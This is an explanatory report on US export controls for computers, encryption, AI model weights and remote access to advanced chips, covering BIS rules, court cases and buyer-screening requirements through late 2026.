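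After CoCom closed, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, with new limits from January 1996. Buyers in tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Buyers in tier 2, which included most of Latin America and South-East Asia, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) without one. In tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000. The government allowed almost no sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

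The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 then rose as follows:

| Date of announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 (in force January 1996) | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit stayed the same for more than three years and then rose about 27-fold in the next two and a half. Part of the delay was political. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded with a law that required exporters to give notice of sales to tier 3 countries above 2,000 MTOPS, and required the president to wait 180 days before raising that threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept getting faster, and in 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop by pointing out that the government's export limits covered it.

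GAO criticised both the limits and the reasons for raising them. The decision behind the 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study of foreign availability. In 1998 GAO found that the study had too little evidence for its claim that such computers were too widely available to control. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated foreign sales, and these subsidiaries had to follow American rules. GAO also objected that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers.

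In December 2000, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) called the system for controlling computer exports ineffective. The limits applied to single machines, but a buyer could link many smaller computers to match the performance of a controlled one. GAO concluded that MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) was no longer a useful measure for export control. In 2002, it found that the government had not properly justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the measure in 2006.

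These criticisms are compatible, because a limit can be too low for ordinary trade while the government still lacks good evidence for a new one. BIS has since dealt with part of the problem of linked machines. Morrison Foerster explain that its November 2026 rule on remote access adds up the chips that serve restricted customers across linked data centres, so an operator cannot escape the limit by splitting the work between sites.

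### Encryption

American controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, are the closest precedent for a control on AI software. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions, though from 1992 it readily approved mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. By 1996 banks, software companies and ordinary internet users needed encryption too.

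Companies that followed the export limits on key length were selling foreign customers weak protection. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

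The treatment of published code was harder to defend. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that a textbook containing printed encryption programs needed no licence. It then ruled that a floppy disk with the same programs was a munition. Karn sued and lost in the district court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success when he challenged the licensing of an encryption program he wanted to publish. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed, but the court withdrew their opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the new rules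 were lawful.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also lifted controls on publicly available source code if the publisher notified the government. A licence exception called ENC replaced most individual licences. The pressure for these changes came partly from the courts and partly from American companies' loss of sales to foreign suppliers of strong encryption.

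Encryption never left the control list entirely. The January 2025 list still covers many products with keys longer than 56 bits, but it lets exporters use License Exception ENC for many of them and exempts items such as bank cards and ordinary mobile phones. It also states that encryption software is controlled because of what it does, not because of the information it contains. The government had relied on this distinction in its dispute over whether code is speech.

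Like encryption software, AI weights have mostly civilian uses, cross borders at almost no cost and are available from foreign suppliers. For both, a control that exempts publication leaves the most complete form of release unrestricted.

Model weights differ from encryption software in ways that mostly favour the regulator. A competent programmer can rebuild an encryption method from a few printed pages, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model's weights from a paper describing the model. Controls on weights also burden customers less, because a foreign customer can use a model that stays on the supplier's servers, while encryption software has to run on the user's own equipment to keep data secret from everyone else. The free-speech argument may also be weaker, because programmers read source code and nobody reads weights in the same way, though none of the encryption cases dealt with weights.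 The encryption record is a strong warning against trying to license published models, but it is much less relevant to weights that a company keeps secret.

### The 2025 control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, meaning the additions and multiplications a computer performs. BIS chose this limit partly because a control on weaker models' weights would not have worked. Companies already stored those weights around the world, and foreign sources offered similar ones.

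The rule gives a method for estimating the count. In a simple network, each parameter requires two operations when the model processes a piece of training data and four more when the computer works out how to adjust the weights. This gives

operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of training data.

For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) that trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens (40 trillion) uses

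6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

just under the limit. With 5 × 10^13 tokens the result is 1.2 × 10^26, and the weights come under control. The same model would reach the limit at about 41.7 trillion tokens. The formula has to count only the parameters that the computer actually uses for each token. Many large models use a small fraction of theirs at a time, so a model with more parameters can have a lower count.

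Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, and in some cases so did another model's training. If more than a tenth of a new model's training used unpublished answers from a closed model, the developer had to add the operations spent training the closed model and producing the answers. For example, if a developer spent 3 × 10^25 operations training a new model mostly on such answers, and the closed model had taken 9 × 10^25 to train, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 plus the operations spent producing the answers. This provision targeted distillation, but a company that had copied a competitor's model through hosted access would often not know how many operations to add.

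#### Published weights and weaker models

The entry did not cover published weights, however much computing power went into training them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, nobody was then known to have released an open-weight model above the limit, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. The bureau judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to safety researchers, small companies and others outweighed the risks. A company therefore needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for everyone. The rule's security guidelines for data centres, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, also exempted intentional publication.

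Closed models were also exempt if they were weaker than the best published model. Officials would estimate how many operations it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model that could match it on a range of common benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence under this entry. This was in effect an automatic test of foreign availability, and it could only loosen the control, because the estimate was not to fall as training methods improved. A strong open-weight release from China could therefore have exempted American closed models.

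A developer could also train published weights further without making them subject to control. The entry allowed extra training of up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the estimate for the best published model, whichever was higher. If that estimate were 3 × 10^26, the allowance would be 7.5 × 10^25. The rule's introduction gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation is the entry, which gives 2.5 × 10^25.

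#### Weights trained abroad

The control also covered closed models above the limit that foreign companies trained outside the United States, if they used advanced chips or servers subject to US rules. BIS treated the data centre as a plant and the weights as its product. Later training on other chips would not have freed a model from the control. Companies in close partner countries could, however, use an exception instead of applying for a licence.

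This large claim of authority depended on American control of the chip supply, so it could not cover a model that a Chinese company had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

### The rule's legal history

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, effective 13 January. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it, including the control on weights, until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

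The announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that a formal notice was still to come. A Kirkland & Ellis alert that month (2025) said in a heading that the rule was currently in effect. The entry for weights stayed on the control list for the next 18 months, but the government had said it would not enforce it.

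BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, rather than in May 2025, when it published its rule on remote access to chips. Holland & Knight report that this removed ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. BIS kept some other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. The control on weights was never enforced, so there is no record of how it would have worked in practice.

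### Training limits and capability tests

BIS called the number of training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures. One advantage of this measure is that developers set a computing budget before training, so they can know early whether they will need a licence. Another is that the count does not depend on which questions a tester asks.

But computing power indicates ability only if the training method stays the same. A developer with a better method can train an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the limit. The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers, so it doesn't change when a model works on a problem for hours with software tools, even though the model may then do things it could not do in a quick reply. A small model built for biology could be more dangerous in that field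 than a much larger general one. And a company may train a very large model for something harmless, such as making films, and still need a licence.

Companies also design products to fit under a limit. After the chip controls of October 2022, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with slower chip-to-chip connections, and BIS rewrote the limits a year later. A model developer could likewise stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a limit of 10^26.

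A government could instead control models that reach a set score on a test of a dangerous ability. British and American officials tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. A limit at 25 steps would have covered the leading American models but not Kimi K3, regardless of how much computing power had gone into each. Such a limit is closer to what worries the government, and the test also shows directly whether comparable models are available abroad.

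Tests also have drawbacks. The developer learns the result only after paying for the training. The score depends on the tools and time that the testers allow, and a model may do worse in a test than in real use. A company that wants to avoid a licence has a reason to run weak tests. Testers would also have to examine the model without its safeguards, because anyone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards. Once most new models pass a test, it no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest, so officials would have to keep replacing it.

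The AI Diffusion Rule combined the two approaches but left a gap. It used computing power to bring models under control and general benchmarks to release them. A closed model could escape control because it scored below the best open model overall, even if it was much better at attacking networks. A better rule would probably use computing power to select models for testing, and tests of specific dangerous abilities to decide which ones need a licence. Specialised models would need testing even below the general computing limit. The experience with computer exports in the 1990s is also a reason to give each limit an expiry date, so that officials have to justify keeping it.

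When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Claude models in June 2026, it named the models instead of using either kind of limit. This made clear which models the order covered, but other developers could not tell from it whether their next model would need a licence.

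## Deciding whether remote access is an export

Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks an AI model running on a server in Virginia to find the faults in a program. The server sends its answer to Lyon, and the model's weights stay on the server. The company that runs the model has let a foreigner use something very capable, but it has sent only text abroad.

Most US licence requirements apply to an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. If the engineer's session is none of these, BIS has no ordinary way to require a licence for it, however dangerous the model is. In June 2026 the Commerce Department assumed that foreign access was an export when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence for it, although BIS had told cloud companies something close to the opposite for the previous 17 years.

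### BIS's advice to cloud companies

BIS set out its position in three advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how the rules apply to particular facts. In January 2009 it considered firms that rent out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) concluded that such a firm provides a service that the EAR do not cover, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The firm did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. If it also sent them controlled software or unpublished manuals, it would be exporting those. If a foreign customer took home results computed on the rented machines, the firm was not the exporter of those results, because the customer got the main benefit from them. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this reasoning somewhat at odds with the usual view that giving a foreigner access to technical data is an export.

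The opinion still left BIS two ways to restrict remote use. First, Americans need a licence to provide any service, even one that is not an export, if they know it will directly help anyone to make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries to make missiles. Being aware of a high probability that it will do so counts as knowing. Second, some computers had gone abroad under a licence exception, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. This condition still bound a cloud company that held such computers, unless it could not tell which computer a customer was using.

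The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reports that in the second opinion, issued in January 2011, BIS required no deemed-export licence for a cloud provider's own foreign IT administrators.

BIS came closest to the engineer's case in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), which concerns online shops whose foreign customers use an application on a US server instead of downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the customer sends in data and gets processed data back. This was true even when foreign governments used encryption software that the seller would have needed a licence to send them. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), the opinion completed the guidance on how providers could serve foreign customers without a licence. Export Law Blog objected in *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* that such a customer can use the program just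 as if it were on their own computer. The objection has some force, because a control that stops the download but allows remote use protects the program from copying without limiting what a foreign government can do with it.

Cloud companies relied on these opinions, and BIS still had all three on its website in mid-2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in an article on Mondaq (2026). But the opinions fit hosted AI models imperfectly. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to a different answer, and the provider in that case could not see what its customers were running. An AI company supplies the model itself and can usually read the prompts. BIS also wrote in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" when a foreigner uses a hosted program, but it did not explain in which cases.

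### Foreign users inside the United States

If the engineer moves to Boston on a work visa, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers only a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained the term. Someone who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and "potential access" is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Under this test, a model has not been released to an engineer who sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

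The deemed-export rule also excludes compiled programs (object code), even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from them, slowly and with difficulty. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of copying a model through its answers should not make access to the model a release either. This comparison supports the provider's case more for the engineer in Boston than for the one in Lyon, because the exclusion matters only inside the United States. A company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. For users abroad, the provider has to rely on the simpler argument that it sends them no software.

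The essay suggests that Anthropic could also argue that the EAR do not cover software its maker has widely disseminated. This defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the company's case, because if users never receive the model, the company has not disseminated it to them.

### Arguments for treating access as an export

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says that weights are the part of a model that fits export control best. But the weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on them does not apply to the engineer in Lyon or any other ordinary user. It applies to foreign employees who work with the weights directly, and Rozenshtein warns that it might shut out researchers needed to fix a model's faults.

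Even for employees, the argument from weights has a gap. The EAR defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and the Mondaq article points out that Commerce named no item for which the two Claude models were required. Weights could also be considered software in a form that only a computer can use. They would then resemble object code, and the deemed-export rule might not cover them. In January 2025 BIS put weights in the technology part of the control list, but it has since removed the entry.

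A different argument concerns the model's answers, which do cross the border and reach the user. If an answer contains information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for breaking into networks, the answer may itself be technology. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers such answers, and BIS's 2014 remark about exports of technology supports this reading. A provider might cite the 2009 opinion to argue that the customer is responsible for exporting the results of a computation. That argument seems weak here because the customers in 2009 brought their own data and chose the program, whereas an AI company supplies the model that writes the answer.

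This is probably the best legal basis for controlling hosted access, but it supports a much narrower control than the June order. A translation or a corrected spreadsheet contains no controlled technology, and the EAR exclude most information that is already public. A company would need a licence only for certain kinds of answer, and could avoid that by making the model refuse to give them. This basis would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the refusals didn't work, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they did. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Commerce's letter did not mention answers, and that answers the model has yet to write are at most potential access.

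Commerce might also argue that the provider gradually hands over the model through its answers, a process known as distillation. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way. The essay replies that the mere possibility of distillation is not a release, but this is less convincing when a customer is actually doing it. The engineer's few hundred prompts transfer almost nothing, while a customer who sends millions to train a competing model may obtain know-how worth controlling, even though the result is an imitation and not the original weights. The risk therefore seems a better reason to license bulk use, or to make providers watch for distillation, than to license every foreign user.

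In the June letter, Commerce treated access as a release of the models. It relied on a power in ECRA to set interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Mondaq article calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a requirement that covers every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

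Sanctions law does not depend on what counts as an export. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate many kinds of transaction. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of BIS's is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review essay judges this route even shakier than relying on the EAR.

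### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle part of the dispute by amending ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued its November rule, and it will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

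According to WilmerHale, BIS had argued for the bill, apparently assuming that it needed new powers to control remote access. Rozenshtein infers from the House's vote that existing law does not cover hosted software. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about what existing law covers, and only one chamber has passed this one.

The bill would give BIS the power to require licences for remote use, but BIS would still have to decide which uses need one. For chips this would be fairly easy, because the control list already covers them. Model weights have been off the list since 19 November, so even if the bill became law, the engineer in Lyon could keep using the model until BIS listed it or sent its maker a letter. The Mondaq article suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, and publish the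 technical limits that concern it. Other developers could then tell whether their models were covered.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For chips, BIS went ahead without the bill. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of such chips while Chinese demand for imports fell. BIS (2026) announced its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

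The licence requirement applies to the movement or change of use of the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The requirement applies in every foreign country, no licence exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

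Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips that these companies can use. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of

989 × 16 = 15,824.

The limit then corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips.

At this figure, 758 H100s come to 11,994,592 and stay just under the limit, and one more takes the total over it. National Law Review uses a slightly higher figure for the H100, so that the 758th chip already exceeds the limit. Its estimates for some other chips show how quickly the number falls with newer hardware:

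| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit. Running at full speed without a break, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A cluster of that size is much more useful for adapting an existing model or running one for many users. The rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP of computing power in a year without a licence, more than twice as much as this cluster provides.

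BIS counts the chips in linked data centres together. Sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one, and a digital connection is enough. It is less clear whether to combine different customers' chips. The rule refers to "companies", so two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would probably exceed the limit together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats the limit as applying to a single company.

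#### What suppliers and operators have to do

BIS now expects a chip supplier to find out how a data centre buying its chips screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a prohibited use would require a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

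The recipient has its own licensing duty after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later wants to offer 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, the operator must get a licence first. It cannot avoid this by building the chips into foreign-made servers, because the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of American parts does not apply where someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

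Data centres that already provided computing power on this scale before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, so an operator may have to apply before it knows whether BIS will change the terms. The exemption for recommendation systems is also uncertain, because Katten found a passage in BIS's introduction under which operators serving these systems would also need a licence after 90 days.

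BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this always covered chips in a data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing power. A centre that rented 250 of its 400 H100s to a Chinese company would be under the new limit but would break the 2023 rule as BIS reads it. One that rented out 1,000 of its 10,000 would exceed only the new limit. BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and many operators could fairly reply that BIS had not published this reading when they signed their contracts.

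### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS has a better case for the November rule than Commerce had for the June order, because the chips were exported and the US government has long attached conditions to how foreign buyers use American goods. The computers in the 2009 opinion came with a ban on remote use by nationals of certain countries. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made screening customers to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition for some chip licences.

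WilmerHale object that the November rule seems to control the provision of computing power as a service, as well as the export of chips. BIS said in 2009 that this service was outside the EAR, and Congress has not passed the bill that would extend BIS's powers. The objection is strongest where no chip moves. When the Malaysian operator takes on a tenant from Shanghai, BIS calls the change of use a transfer, but the operator has only signed a contract for a service. The legal basis for the 90-day provision is weaker still, because WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for an existing data centre that carries on as before. The government also seems to have had doubts about issuing the rule. Unusually, BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement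 between agencies.

A court might uphold the rule for new shipments and reject it for chips already installed abroad. New shipments matter more for future supply, but such a ruling would let operators keep renting their installed chips to Chinese companies for as long as the chips remained useful.

### Whether the rule reaches hosted models

The November rule does not affect the engineer in Lyon unless the engineer's employer belongs to a Chinese company or another restricted one, and even then it would not apply while the model runs in Virginia. The requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore need a licensed data centre to train its model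 in Malaysia but not in Virginia, an odd result for a rule meant to limit Chinese access to computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would probably let BIS close this gap, since chips in the United States are also subject to the EAR.

The law is less clear when a model runs abroad. Suppose an American AI company rents chips in Frankfurt and sells hosted access to companies in Shanghai. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, that the rule covers computing power for a customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company". The data centre may need a licence if "providing" includes hosted access and the computing power behind the Chinese companies' use passes the limit, but not if it means only handing over a trained model. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes access used "to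 train or supply models", which fits both readings.

Counting chips is also difficult for hosted models, because a chip in Frankfurt may process prompts from Shanghai and Lyon within the same second. BIS could count every chip that might serve the Chinese companies, or only their share of the work, and the totals could differ a thousandfold. Until BIS explains which method it uses, the AI company could avoid the problem by sending the Shanghai companies' prompts to servers in Virginia.

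## Judging the foreign partner

To tell whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter has to find out who the customer is. It usually starts with the country of delivery, which is easy to check. It then looks at the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, searches government lists of restricted parties, works out who owns the customer and in what shares, and asks what the item is for. If the deal involves know-how, it also checks the nationality of the staff. A sale can need a licence even if the customer fails only one of these tests.

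### Destination and the 2025 tiers

Orders, shipping documents and the delivery address show where an item is going, but a buyer can hide the real destination by having the goods delivered to a country where exports need no licence and sending them on from there. Governments therefore classify friendly and neutral countries as well as rivals, as the United States did for computers in the 1990s.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put every foreign country in one of three tiers. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) gives the members and terms:

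| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of controlled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No individual licence for companies based in the tier, if they signed a certificate | No individual licence, if the storage site met security standards |
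| Middle | All others | Presumption of approval up to a limit for each country, then refusal | Presumption of denial |
| Bottom | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The limit for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. A government could double it by giving Washington formal assurances. Large American cloud companies could build in middle-tier countries under a general authorisation, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of them.

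Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, Portugal and Greece, all NATO members, were in the middle tier and had the same limit as countries with no American alliance. Their companies could not avoid this limit by opening an office in Germany, because the top tier's exception for chips depended on where a company had its headquarters. The terms for model weights were harsher, and a hospital in Warsaw that wanted a copy of a controlled model faced the same presumption of denial as one in Shanghai.

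On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission objected to its limits on some member states and said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The American chip makers' association, SIA (2025), also complained to BIS that some provisions were impractical. BIS later accepted part of the criticism, saying in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the rule would have undermined diplomatic relations with certain countries, as Mondaq (2026) reports.

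### The November 2026 country requirements

The November rule abolished the tiers. Chips can now go to Warsaw without a licence unless one is required because of the buyer or the use. BIS instead added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. It reviews applications for these countries case by case. According to National Law Review, its criteria include how well the country's own export controls work and how far the country's officials help BIS with enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

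Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes the exception for American recipients as available when either the end user or the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the chips) is American. To use the exception, a supplier must send BIS monthly reports that name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

This exception does not cover the separate requirement for data centres with large Chinese customers, which applies to American-owned centres too.

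According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS reviews applications for countries in groups D:1 and D:4 with a presumption of approval, although it created those groups because of national security and missile concerns. Oddly, this puts an application for Saudi Arabia, a D:4 country, in a better starting position than one for Singapore.

In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from Group D:4 to Group A:5, alongside close US allies. That would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. But *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the July rule, keeps the requirement unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on an approved list. This is stricter than the American exception in Singapore, where one American party seems to be enough.

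UAE government agencies are on the list, but their approval does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), the companies on the list are two Emirati firms and eight large American technology firms, together with their subsidiaries. The two Emirati firms must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant. The November rule did not change these arrangements.

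### Alliance or diversion record

The 2025 tiers mostly followed alliances, and the list of five countries follows diversion risk. An alliance is easy to look up and gives some idea of what a foreign government wants, but it is a poor guide to how that country's companies will behave. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling equipment to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and both countries were in the top tier in 2025.

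For chips, a diversion record is closer to what BIS needs to know. It also gives governments a reason to improve, because Malaysia can tighten its customs checks much sooner than it can become an American ally. But diversion is recorded only after it happens, and smugglers can move to a country that is not yet on the list. The record can also be ambiguous, because imports can rise without smuggling. National Law Review suggests that many of South-East Asia's imported chips served Chinese tenants, an arrangement that companies then believed was legal. A new data centre for local banks would also raise imports.

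The UAE's status reflects both considerations, as well as investment. *News and Updates* (BIS, 2026), in announcing the July rule, cites the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. It also mentions a promise to match Emirati investments in AI with investments in American data centres. That promise is not evidence that chips won't be diverted, though it may be a good reason for a trade deal.

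Neither alliance nor a record on smuggled chips is a good way to sort countries for hosted access. Someone who resells accounts doesn't need a port or warehouse, so a country's smuggling record is a poor guide to the risk. Alliance probably matters more for a copy of the weights, because the supplier depends on the host government to prosecute thieves and not to take the weights itself.

### Headquarters and ultimate parent

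Exporters of advanced chips have to check the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent as well as the delivery address, because an address in Singapore does not show who controls the buyer. Enough exporters were unsure about this that BIS restated it in its May 2026 guidance. A bureau spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023.

Company registers, annual reports and corporate group charts usually show the parent. A Chinese group can obscure the link by spinning off its foreign business or placing it under a holding company in a third country. The November rule's checks on data centres' customers are meant to prevent this. Holland & Knight read these checks as taking a broad view of the "ultimate parent" that includes control as well as ownership. On that reading, a company could fall under the rule if a Chinese founder had a small shareholding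 and the power to appoint the board.

A company can also change its headquarters openly and lawfully, and BIS is encouraging the two Emirati companies to do so. The change would give the United States more legal power over the owner, but the buildings and chips may stay where they are, so an inspector would still have to check the same servers.

### Named parties and their affiliates

The exporter next searches the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists, including BIS's Entity List and Military End-User List and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies. The search takes minutes, but the exporter has to repeat it because a long-standing customer may be added to a list between shipments, as Applied Materials' customer was in 2020.

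A restricted party can evade the search by using an alias or a new company. Sometimes the seller's own staff know that the buyer is restricted. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to restricted organisations.

For years a restricted company could also buy through a subsidiary, because the lists applied only to the companies they named. BIS tried to end this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS adds the listed parties' stakes together. If one listed company holds 30 per cent of a firm and another holds 20 per cent, the firm comes under the rule.

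Indirect stakes count too. Suppose a listed company owns 50 per cent of a holding company, which owns 50 per cent of a factory. The holding company comes under the rule, so its stake in the factory counts in full and the factory does too, although the listed company's economic share is only

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent.

If the listed company owned 49 per cent of the holding company, neither the holding company nor the factory would come under the rule, even if the holding company owned the whole factory. Because the rule depends on ownership and not control, a listed company could avoid it by cutting its stake from 50 to 49 per cent while keeping its seats on the board. American companies are exempt regardless of who owns them.

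If several listed parties own a firm, the firm is subject to the strictest restriction on any of them, even if that owner has a smaller stake. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), BIS also requires an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, to find out or apply for a licence. Finding out can be hard because many private companies do not publish their shareholders and the government's list will not name the affiliates.

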